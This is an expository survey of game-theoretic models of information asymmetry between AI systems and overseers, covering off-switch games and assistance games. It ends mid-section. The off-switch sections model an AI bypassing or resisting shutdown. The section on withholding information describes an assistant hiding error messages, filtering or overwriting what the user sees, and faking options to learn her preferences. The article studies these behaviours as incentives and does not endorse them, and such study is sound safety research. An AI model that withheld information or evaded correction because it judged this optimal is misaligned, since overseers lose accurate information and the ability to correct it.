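# Formal models of information asymmetry between AI systems and their developers or overseers

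## What it means for an AI system to know more than its overseers

Information asymmetry exists when one party to an interaction has information about it that the other lacks. Economists have long studied it between employers and employees, and between shareholders and managers. It also arises between an AI system and its overseers, the people who judge, approve, correct or reward what the system does. During training, the overseers are the developers. A system may have information about the world, its task or itself that its overseers lack. Researchers in game theory, causal modelling, contract theory, complexity theory and epistemic logic have modelled this asymmetry formally and proved what follows from it. Most of their models use the same small set of tools.

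In these models, saying that a system "knows" something means roughly that its behaviour can depend on it. Using the word this way doesn't require a view about machine minds.

An AI system can know more than its overseers for three reasons. First, it may have seen more. A coding agent that runs four hundred commands sees every output, while the engineer who reviews its work sees only a summary. Second, it may infer more from the same data. A strong model and a human reviewer can read the same program, and only the model finds the bug. Third, the fact in question may concern the system itself, such as what aim its training left it with or what reasoning produced an answer. Developers can inspect every parameter in a neural network and still be unable to read such facts from them. The system may also be unable to report these facts, even though they affect its behavior.

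LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an information gap of this kind is enough to cause problems on its own. Even a system with a perfectly specified objective could fail the people it works for, because they cannot monitor or verify its outputs. The human also has private information about what she wants, which a system may have to learn from her even if it knows everything else.

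### States, priors and signals

The standard representation starts with a set of states, each a full description of everything in the model that affects how good an outcome is. If the only thing that matters is whether a software patch is sound or flawed, there are two states.

The prior is the probability each party gives to each state before seeing anything. Most models assume a common prior, meaning that all parties start with the same probabilities. Here, the prior is one half for each state.

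The next part of the model is the observation structure, which gives the probability of what each party sees in each state. Suppose an automatic test passes a sound patch with probability 3/4 and a flawed one with probability 1/4. The system runs the test twice, and the runs err independently. The reviewer sees only the first result.

Both parties then update by Bayes' rule, which weights each state by its prior probability and by how likely that state made the observation. If the first run is a pass, the reviewer's belief that the patch is sound becomes

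(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

The system can use both results. The numbers below follow an example in Liang's (2022) graduate lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*.

| What the system sees | Probability if sound | Probability if flawed | Overall probability | Belief that the patch is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 9/16 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 9/10 |
| One pass, one fail | 6/16 | 6/16 | 6/16 | 1/2 |
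| Two fails | 1/16 | 9/16 | 5/16 | 1/10 |

So if the patch passes and then fails, the reviewer thinks the probability that it is sound is 3/4, and the system thinks it is 1/2. Neither has made a mistake, because they started from the same prior and applied the same rule to different evidence.

This formalism cannot represent a system that infers more than its overseer from the same data. Two Bayesians with the same prior and the same observation must hold the same belief, because skill and effort play no part in Bayes' rule. Modelling differences in computing power requires other mathematics. Facts about the system itself, such as its aim, are easier to include. The modeller adds them to the description of the state and gives the overseer a signal that carries no information about them. Game theorists call a party's private information its type.

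### Common knowledge

Each party also has to reason about what the other has seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The fact is then common knowledge. Models of information asymmetry usually assume that their own set-up, meaning the states, the prior and the observation structure, is common knowledge. The reviewer does not know what the second test showed, but it is common knowledge between her and the system that there was a second test and how reliable it was.

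A theorem in Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, shows how strong the assumption is. If two people share a prior, and their updated beliefs about an event are common knowledge, then those beliefs are equal. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Each person privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads gives probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

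On this account, a system and its overseer cannot remain in open disagreement. Even so, asking the system for its probability may not be enough for oversight, for at least two reasons. First, Aumann's people tell each other their beliefs "and trust each other", and an overseer may have no grounds for trusting the system. Second, a probability alone doesn't show the evidence behind it. In a variant of the coin example, each person makes four tosses, one getting three heads and the other three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. They announce 2/3 and 1/3, as before. Those numbers could have come from one toss or from many, so neither person can tell how far to move their own estimate. Aumann's theorem implies that repeated announcements will eventually bring them to agreement, but how they get there is much less obvious.

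Two agents can also agree on a probability while having different information. Liang gives an example with four equally likely states, in which one agent can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other can tell whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. The true state is 1, and both agents estimate the probability that the state is in {1, 4}. Each says one half, so they agree immediately, and they learn nothing more by discussing their probabilities. If they had pooled their observations, they would have known that the state was 1 and therefore in {1, 4}. So a system that agrees with its overseer may still have information that would change her answer.

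The common prior is also open to doubt. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noticed that his own theorem could count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, though he thought systematic errors in reasoning might explain the disagreement. The assumption is harder to defend for a person and a trained network, because it is hard to say at what starting point the two would have had the same information.

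### When one signal is better than another

Erasing the second of the system's two test results leaves exactly the reviewer's signal. Adding noise to a signal or discarding part of it is called garbling. Garbling gives "knows more" a precise meaning, because we can define signal X as at least as informative as signal Y if Y can be produced by garbling X. The rule for garbling must be the same in every state, since a rule that varied with the state would add information that wasn't in X.

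Another approach compares signals by their use in decisions. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician can achieve with the first any pattern of expected losses that she could achieve with the second. He showed that X is more informative than Y in this sense whenever Y is a garbling of X, because someone who holds X can garble it herself and then act as a holder of Y would. He could prove the converse only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, reported that Sherman and Stein had proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof without that restriction. The two comparisons are therefore equivalent, so if Y is not a garbling of X, there is some decision problem in which Y is the better signal to have.

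Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of signals unranked. Suppose the patch is sound, insecure or slow, and one tool detects only insecurity while another detects only slowness. Neither tool's result can be produced by garbling the other's, and which tool is better depends on whether the reviewer cares more about attackers or delays. A system therefore rarely knows more than its overseer in Blackwell's sense, because the overseer knows more about some things, including her own wishes, while the system knows more about others.

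Even where Blackwell's ordering applies, a less informed overseer can have information that the system lacks. In the two-state case, suppose the system has a test that is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer runs a separate test that is right 75% of the time. Randomly flipping the system's result in 3 cases out of 16 produces a signal exactly as reliable as hers, so her signal ranks below the system's. But her result still gives the system new information. If its test says "flawed" and hers says "sound", the system puts the chance of a flaw at 90%, she puts it at 25%, and the correct probability given both results is 75%. For this reason, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion, under which a party has no private information only if the other can work out that party's observation from their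 own.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

Looking at free evidence never lowers the expected payoff for a single agent who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best act. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

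The proof takes a few lines. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected payoff that comes from the cases where the observation turns out to be k. An agent who decides without looking must choose one act for all cases, and gets

max over j of [ f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … ].

An agent who looks first can choose a separate act for each observation, and gets

[ max over j of f(j, 1) ] + [ max over j of f(j, 2) ] + …

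The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the agent who looks can still choose the same act every time. It is strictly larger unless one act is best whatever the agent observes.

That last condition matters for oversight. Suppose the reviewer earns 1 for a correct verdict on the patch and 0 for a wrong one. With no test she expects 1/2, and with one test she expects 3/4. The second test adds nothing, as an exercise of Liang's shows, because after a pass and a fail she is at even odds and might as well go with the first result. The system knows more than she does, but this makes no difference to her expected payoff. Suppose instead that approving a sound patch earns 1, approving a flawed one loses 4 and rejecting earns 0. After a single pass she expects 3/4 − 4 × 1/4 = −1/4 from approving, so she rejects even then and never approves a patch. With both results she would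 approve after two passes, which happen 5/16 of the time, and expect 9/10 − 4 × 1/10 = 1/2 when they do. The same gap in information that made no difference under the first payoffs now lowers her expected payoff by 5/32 per patch.

The theorem assumes that the observation costs nothing, does not change the state, and does not cause anyone else to react. The last assumption can fail in games, unlike in single-agent decisions. Suppose two risk-averse farmers know that hail will destroy one of their harvests, but not whose. They would agree in advance to share what survives. If a forecast first tells both of them whose field the hail will hit, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to agree. Judged before the forecast arrives, both farmers would be better off without it.

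### Shared payoffs and different payoffs

Whether information can harm the players in a game depends a good deal on whether they want the same thing. Emmons and colleagues cite older results showing that making something common knowledge can leave every player worse off when their interests compete. They also cite results showing that more information makes the equilibria better for everyone when all players receive the same payoff and move once, simultaneously.

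The main model with shared payoffs in AI safety is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which was also their name for the game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on the state of the world, both their actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The first state and θ are drawn at random from a prior that both know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did, and then the state changes. The solution of interest is the optimal policy pair, the pair of strategies with the highest expected shared payoff.

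In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot's prior is uniform. If the human acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers only that θ is above 1/2, estimates it at 3/4 on average and makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She gives up 0.04 in the value of her own work to convey her preference to the robot. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, and both behaviours result from the shared payoff.

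The example works only if the robot interprets "one of each" the way she means it, and shared payoffs do not guarantee that. A couple who lose each other in a department store both want to reunite but can still wait on different floors. The optimal policy pair is the best the human and robot could do if they had agreed on a plan before the human saw θ, and real people and systems may not have made such an agreement.

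In the original assistance game, the human's preferences, θ, are the only private information, and finding the optimal pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for one agent. Emmons and colleagues study a version in which each party also has its own partial view of the world, so each has something to tell the other. This version is closer to real oversight but much harder to solve, because the reduction no longer holds in general.

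Economists usually assume instead that the parties want different things. In a principal–agent model, a principal delegates a task to an agent with its own interests and tries to set incentives that align those interests with hers. LaCroix sets out the standard distinction between hidden information, where the principal cannot fully assess the agent's abilities or characteristics before they make a contract, and hidden action, where she cannot observe whether what the agent does afterward serves her. An AI system can present both problems at once.

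It is disputed which picture fits AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that in AI, unlike in human affairs, misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry, because if people could characterize the right reward function they could program it in. That last step is weak, because developers train a modern system and see what aims result rather than writing the aims in directly. If training can produce aims that nobody chose, a model in which the system and its developers have different payoffs may be the right one even when the developers know exactly what they want.

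### What the overseer must already know

All of these models assume that the overseer already knows something. Emmons and colleagues show that if the human knows the rules of the game and the AI's policy, meaning how it acts on whatever it sees, she can form calibrated beliefs about the world even while the AI is degrading her view. Beliefs are calibrated when things she thinks 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. If she doesn't know the policy, a prior over the policies the AI might have is enough, provided that the prior is also calibrated.

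Aumann remarked that assuming common knowledge of who can see what loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each party gets its information. This is a standard reply to the objection that the assumption is too strong. Liang shows how to construct such a description. If the reviewer is unsure whether the system ran a second test, the two states, sound and flawed, become four, each with or without the second test. She can then assign an ordinary probability to the system having run it. This method is valid, but it still requires her to have a prior over what the system might have seen, and the system has to know that prior. The model also leaves out any possibility that has never occurred to her.

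A modeller also can't assume that "nearly common knowledge" is good enough. Liang retells the email game, which Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989. Two players would both gain from taking a risky action together when conditions are right, but either loses heavily by taking it alone. Only the first player learns the conditions. If they are right, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost, which has a small chance of happening each time. If the first player plays safe when conditions are wrong, then in equilibrium neither player ever takes the risk, however many confirmations have arrived. A player who gets no reply thinks it more likely that their own last message was lost than that the reply was. The other player would play safe without that message, so this player does too, and the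 same reasoning applies after each further confirmation. A plan that works when the overseer and the system have common knowledge of the situation can therefore fail when they only know a great deal about what each other knows.

A useful question about any formal model in which an AI system knows more than its overseer is what the overseer must already know for the model to apply.

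## The off switch when human and AI each see part of the picture

The simplest model of an AI deferring to its overseer concerns shutdown, and it assumes that the overseer already knows everything relevant. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a system that works for a human would leave the switch working.

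### The original game

The AI is considering one action, which is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can take the action without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off. Both receive the same payoff, so this is an assistance game in which U is the human's private information.

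A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The advantage of waiting over the AI's next best option is

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the expected benefit the AI would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would do by acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the AI thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose the AI gives the action a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and waiting is worth 9, so the AI defers even though it is confident. This is another case of Good's theorem about free evidence, because the human's decision is a free observation of whether U is positive.

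The argument works only because her decision depends on U. If the AI were shut down at random, regardless of U, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Her mistakes also weaken the argument. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e in the example above, waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so the AI does better by acting without her once she errs more than one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which her errors become rarer as the stakes rise, and still find that the AI stops deferring to her if she is unreliable enough. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

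The AI's uncertainty is just as important. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a human of limited rationality who signals her preferences to the AI, and find that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. But in the original game, an AI that is less sure than its evidence warrants defers more and is less useful, so developers can't simply add uncertainty until the system is safe.

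### When the AI has private information too

In the original game the AI knows nothing that the human doesn't. That is a strange assumption for a model of shutdown, since the systems that people most worry about being unable to switch off are those that may know far more than their overseers. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. Their game runs as follows:

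1. Chance draws a state from a common prior, and the human and the AI each receive an observation that may depend on it.
2. The AI acts at once, switches itself off, or waits for the human.
3. If the AI waits, the human lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both receive one payoff if the action goes through and another if it doesn't. Either payoff may depend on the state.

The structure of the game is common knowledge. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair.

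Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. She knows which, and the AI doesn't. The AI has some code for the job, which is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. The AI knows which, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unused is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

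| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0, the human's expected payoff from saying yes is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. Overall, their expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

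These answers are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code on both versions. She blocks legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, it avoids the first mistake but not the second. This plan has an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4 and is the unique optimal plan.

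| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI never asks | 1/2 |
| The AI always asks | 1 |
| The AI runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 7/4 |
| Both parties know the version and the code type | 2 |

So an AI with exactly the human's goals, working for a perfectly rational human, bypasses her half the time, which couldn't happen in the original game. The remaining gap of 1/4 arises because the AI can't see the version and so runs legacy code on version 2.0.

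### Who should decide

In some cases one party can safely make every decision. Garber and colleagues call a party's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state to the other party's observation. If the AI's observation is redundant, then in some optimal policy pair the AI always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, then in some optimal policy pair the AI never waits. Both results hold even if the better informed party doesn't know the whole state.

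The proof for the AI's side starts by replacing the AI's observation with an exact copy of the human's. The human then knows everything the AI sees, so always waiting for her to decide is optimal. Restoring the AI's original observation can't raise the best achievable payoff, because that observation is only a noisier version of hers. It also doesn't change the payoff from always waiting, since that plan never uses what the AI sees. Always waiting is therefore still optimal.

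Redundancy is a strict condition. If a reviewer runs her own test of a patch, her observation isn't redundant even if her test is less reliable than the system's, so the theorem doesn't justify the system in ignoring her. An overseer's observation also isn't redundant if she alone knows something relevant about what she wants. Most real cases probably fall between the two extremes.

### A better informed human who is asked less

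Garber and colleagues use a second version of the file example to show that the AI doesn't always ask more often as the human learns more, even though it can always ask when she knows everything it knows. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. The AI sees the type, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
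| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she says yes. If it is 1, she says no, because running the code is worse on average than not running it. The AI does best by asking every time, which earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can see the full version number, she still says no on version 1.0 but says yes on version 1.1, because (−2 + 3)/2 is positive. If the AI kept asking every time, the pair would earn 7/6, which is more than before. The AI can now do better by running type A code without asking, which raises the payoff to (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Giving the human more information therefore raises the payoff and makes the AI ask her half as often.

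The reason is that her answers about type A code change. When she saw only one digit, she blocked it on both 1.0 and 1.1. Asking was worthwhile because it avoided a loss of 2 on 1.1 and gave up a gain of only 1 on 1.0. With the full number, she still blocks it on 1.0 but approves it on 1.1, so asking now gives up the gain without avoiding the loss.

Making the AI less informed can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. It sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. The programmer knows whether she is a novice, who benefits from the help, or an expert, who benefits only if there are many bugs. The optimal assistant asks her when there are few or some, and the pair earns 11/6. If the assistant can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the pair earns 5/3. A developer who withheld this information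 to make the assistant more deferential would get less deference and a lower payoff.

More information never lowers the optimal pair's payoff in these games, provided that garbling each party's new signal separately would give back the old one. But the theorem doesn't cover how often the AI asks. Garber and colleagues explain the reversals by noting that better information lets the pair limit the action to sets of states they couldn't pick out before, and the best of these sets may require more questions or fewer. In the three-version game, the extra digit lets them act in every state except the one where acting loses 5.

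### What asking reveals

When an AI asks about some things and not others, the human can learn something from being asked. In the first File Deletion Game, a human who knows the AI's policy can infer from the question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues therefore describe deferral as implicit communication, which can carry one bit of information from the AI to the human. On this view, a change in what either party knows can change which bit is most useful to send, and the AI may then ask less.

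In the file examples, the human would give the same answers even if she drew no conclusion from the AI's decision to ask. In a game from the paper's appendix, that conclusion changes her answer. Put in terms of coins, each party sees one of two fair coins, and the action earns 2 if they differ and loses 1 if they match. Under an optimal plan, the AI acts at once if its coin shows heads and asks if it shows tails. If asked, the human knows that the AI has tails, so she approves only if she has heads. Together they earn (−1 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 3/4 on average. A human who drew no conclusion from being asked would think the coins equally likely to match or differ, so she would always approve, and the pair would average only 1/2.

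How people would behave in her position is an empirical question. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two about each other. Computation is also an obstacle, because deciding whether a game of this kind has a policy pair that earns at least a given amount is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who judges each proposal only on her own observation, without inferring anything from the AI's decision to ask. Her policy and the AI's best reply to it are easy to compute.

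With such a human, a better informed person may still be asked less, and so may the overseer of a less informed AI. The file and bug examples carry over unchanged, so implicit communication can't be the whole explanation for these reversals. What does change is that giving the human more information can now lower the payoff. In this example, she sees something about the row and the AI sees the column:

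| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Case 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Case 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can tell only whether it is case 3, she approves in the other two cases, where the average payoff is 1/4. The AI asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the pair earns (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can tell all three cases apart, she refuses in case 2, where the average payoff is −1/2, and the pair earns only 1/3. The AI would ask about case 2 only when the action was a good idea, but she doesn't infer this from the question. An AI maximizing their shared payoff would therefore have a reason to let her see only whether it is case 3.

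### Letting them talk

One remedy is to let the AI tell the human what it sees. Garber and colleagues add a round of cheap talk, in which each party sends one message before the AI moves. The messages have no direct effect on the payoff. If the AI has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, it can report exactly what it saw, and it always defers to the human in some optimal pair of policies. In the File Deletion Game, the AI would say "legacy" or "modern", the human would decide correctly every time, and the payoff would be 2. If instead the human can report everything she sees, the AI never defers in some optimal pair.

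The effect of a limited vocabulary on deference is less predictable. Adding messages never lowers the optimal payoff, since the parties can ignore the extra ones, but it may reduce deference. For example, an AI with three possible observations and no messages may do best to ask every time. With two messages, it can ask about two of the observations, telling the human which one it has made, and act alone on the third. With three messages, it can go back to asking every time. Restricting what the human can say may also make the AI ask less, because her messages can identify cases worth asking about.

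An AI that communicates in English can report almost any observation, but communication can still be limited by how much the human has time to read. A coding agent could send its reviewer the output of all four hundred commands it ran, but if she has time to read only a summary, the unlimited case doesn't apply.

### Is it harmful not to ask?

These results rest on the strong assumptions that asking for feedback doesn't lower the payoff, that the game lasts one round, and that the parties share a payoff and both know the game. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how easily deference breaks down in the original game when some of these assumptions fail. In its example, there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The AI proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with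 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this problem, because she can then reject a proposal without ordering a shutdown. If asking lowers the payoff, as in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI also has a reason to skip questions whose answers it can mostly predict.

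The other two assumptions are about the AI itself. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that did might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Carey had already objected that the original guarantee requires developers to get an entire prior and reward function right. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *New paper*, Carey instead suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works correctly.

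If all the assumptions hold, there seems to be little reason to object when the AI doesn't ask, because the optimal pair by definition earns the human as much as possible. She would choose the AI that runs legacy code without permission over the one that always asks, because it earns her 7/4 instead of 1. Freedman and Gleave similarly argue that an assistant would be practically useless if it sought approval before picking up each mug.

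Garber and colleagues reply that understanding shutdown incentives is useful whether or not shutdown is good, and that the model's payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so a policy that maximizes it may not be best for her. The second reply is stronger, and the File Deletion Game gives a sense of how strong. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 really costs her 10, because it destroys files she needs, and only she knows this. An AI that still runs legacy code without asking now earns her (3 − 10 + 0 + 5)/4 = −1/2 on average. If it always asked, she would refuse every time and get 0. But always asking is the better policy only if the true cost exceeds 8, and the AI believes it is 1. The case for deference here therefore depends on the AI being badly wrong about the payoff and the human knowing better.

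*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes the decision to defer from the payoff calculation. Nayebi's AI has five separate objectives, weighted so that deferring to the human always comes first and doing the task comes last. The AI waits for the human's decision regardless of what either has seen, so giving her more information can't make it ask less. She may still not benefit, because Nayebi proves that an AI can meet the conditions for accepting correction and have a negative expected payoff if the human approves harmful actions. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that she switches the AI off whenever she expects its action to do worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that always asked and could communicate nothing else would earn 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi's version also lets the AI send truthful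 messages, and an AI that always asked and reported which type of code it had would earn the full 2.

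## An assistant that withholds information from the person it helps

In the off-switch games, chance decides what each party sees and the AI can't change it, but real assistants often can. A coding agent can switch logging on or off, and a search assistant reads many pages and passes on a summary. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons that an assistant can have for keeping information from its user, even when it wants exactly what she wants.

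### A game in which the AI can change what the human sees

Their model, the partially observable assistance game, runs over many steps. As in the original assistance game, both parties receive the same reward and only the human knows her preferences, θ. Unlike in the original, either party may have to act without knowing the state. After each step, each party gets its own observation, which can depend on the new state and on both actions, so the AI's action can affect what the human sees. The solution of interest is again the optimal policy pair, and each party's policy can depend on everything that party has seen and done.

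An AI's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but would give the human a strictly more informative signal about the state, whatever action she takes. "More informative" is meant in the garbling sense. Because the two actions must have the same effects, the definition does not cover an assistant that tells her less in order to get more work done.

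Sometimes an optimal assistant exposes its own failures. In one example, an AI tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, she does nothing, because running the experiment would earn −1/2 on average. If the AI switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair earns 1/2 on average. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback can instead reward an AI for hiding error messages.

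The logging example is an instance of a theorem that if the AI has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. To prove it, take an optimal pair in which the AI interferes, and replace each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The human knows everything the AI saw, so she knows when it would have interfered. She can then garble the better signal herself and act as she would have before, which leaves the payoff unchanged.

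### Filtering a list

The AI first has a reason to interfere when it knows something the human doesn't. For example, a human asks for a list of ten CUDA versions. Some are available, and some are compatible with her other software, but only the AI can tell which are compatible. It can communicate only by deleting entries from the list before she sees it. She then picks a version and earns 1 if it is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

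Deleting an entry is interference because leaving it in would have given her more information and changed nothing else. Yet every optimal plan involves deletions. If the AI removes the incompatible versions, she can pick any that remain and always earns 1. If it leaves the list alone, she has to guess, and she is right only about 53% of the time, given that every combination with at least one workable version is equally likely. She doesn't need to know that the AI is filtering, since taking the list at face value leads her to the right choice.

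Despite appearances, this is consistent with Good's theorem that free information can't hurt, once the AI's whole policy is taken into account. Deleting one version, considered alone, only removes a fact. But what the AI deletes depends on what it knows, so a human who knows its policy can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Neither list is a garbling of the other, because the full list also shows which incompatible versions are available.

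Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the AI could have followed a different rule that had the same effects on the state and the reward but gave the human a more informative signal overall. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair in which the AI's policy does not interfere. For each step, they choose, from all the AI policies that belong to some optimal pair, the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy. No policy with the same effects can be more informative than this one. The human could garble such a policy's signal and earn the same payoff, so it would also belong to an optimal pair, but it would leave her less uncertain than the policy already chosen as the best on that measure.

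The theorem extends the single-agent result to cooperating agents who can affect what each other sees. The one-move games in *Positive value of information in games*, by Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, do not include this case.

An assistant can satisfy the policy-level condition and still tamper with everything the human sees. Suppose the human's thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm, and the AI overwrites each reading with its own estimate of the temperature. Every overwrite is an interfering action, but the policy as a whole gives her more information than the thermometer did. How much she learns depends on whether she knows that the readings are now the AI's estimates.

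If the AI can send messages detailed enough to report everything it has seen, it no longer needs to interfere with what the user sees. It can show the user the full list and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues point out that this result assumes reading messages takes no effort and the user understands them perfectly. They expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can write to its user.

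Their definition also ignores what the human already knows, a flaw they acknowledge. Hiding the Linux version she saw a minute ago may count as interference, while showing it to her again instead of something new and useful may not, because neither signal is a garbling of the other. They consider this minor because it doesn't affect their theorems, but it would matter to anyone who used the definition to audit a real assistant.

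### Faking a choice to learn what she wants

The AI may also interfere because it needs information from the human. In the second example, she chooses between two nodes of a computing cluster. Either one node is built around graphics chips (GPUs) and the other around ordinary processors (CPUs), or both are CPU nodes, one with an Intel processor and the other with an AMD processor. Getting the node she prefers is worth 1. Later the AI has to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her, and the right choice is worth 10. It doesn't know her preferences.

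Suppose both nodes are CPU nodes. If the AI shows her this, she picks her favourite processor and earns 1, but the AI doesn't learn whether she prefers CPU or GPU nodes. If it thinks both preferences are equally likely, its later choice earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the AI instead makes one of the nodes look like a GPU node, she chooses the kind of node she prefers, because that matters more to her than the processor. She gets her favourite processor half the time, but the AI's later choice is always right and earns 10, so the average total is 1/2 + 10 = 10.5.

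Here the AI interferes at the level of the policy as well as the action. This is consistent with the theorem, because another optimal pair avoids it. The AI could show her the truth, and she could pick the first node to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean the opposite, ignoring her taste in processors. That also earns 10.5. But few people would act this way without agreeing on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues say that a human acts naively if she picks the action with the highest immediate reward whenever her choice can't affect the state. In this game, every optimal pair includes either a human who doesn't act naively or an AI that interferes at both levels.

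Letting the AI send messages to the human doesn't remove this incentive, because the human is the one who has the missing information. If both can send messages, the first two incentives disappear. There is then an optimal pair of policies in which the human takes what she sees at face value and acts naively, and the AI doesn't interfere at either level.

Emmons and colleagues point out that an assistant with many decisions to make would become a nuisance if it asked the user about each one, but in this example one question about GPUs would be enough. The payoff also counts only the 1/2 that she loses on the first choice because of the fake. It leaves out the possibility that a real user who found out might trust the assistant less afterwards.

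### Showing her less so that she makes fewer mistakes

The third incentive depends on the human making mistakes, and it can exist even when neither party has private information. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff). She makes fewer mistakes when β is higher, and for any given β she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

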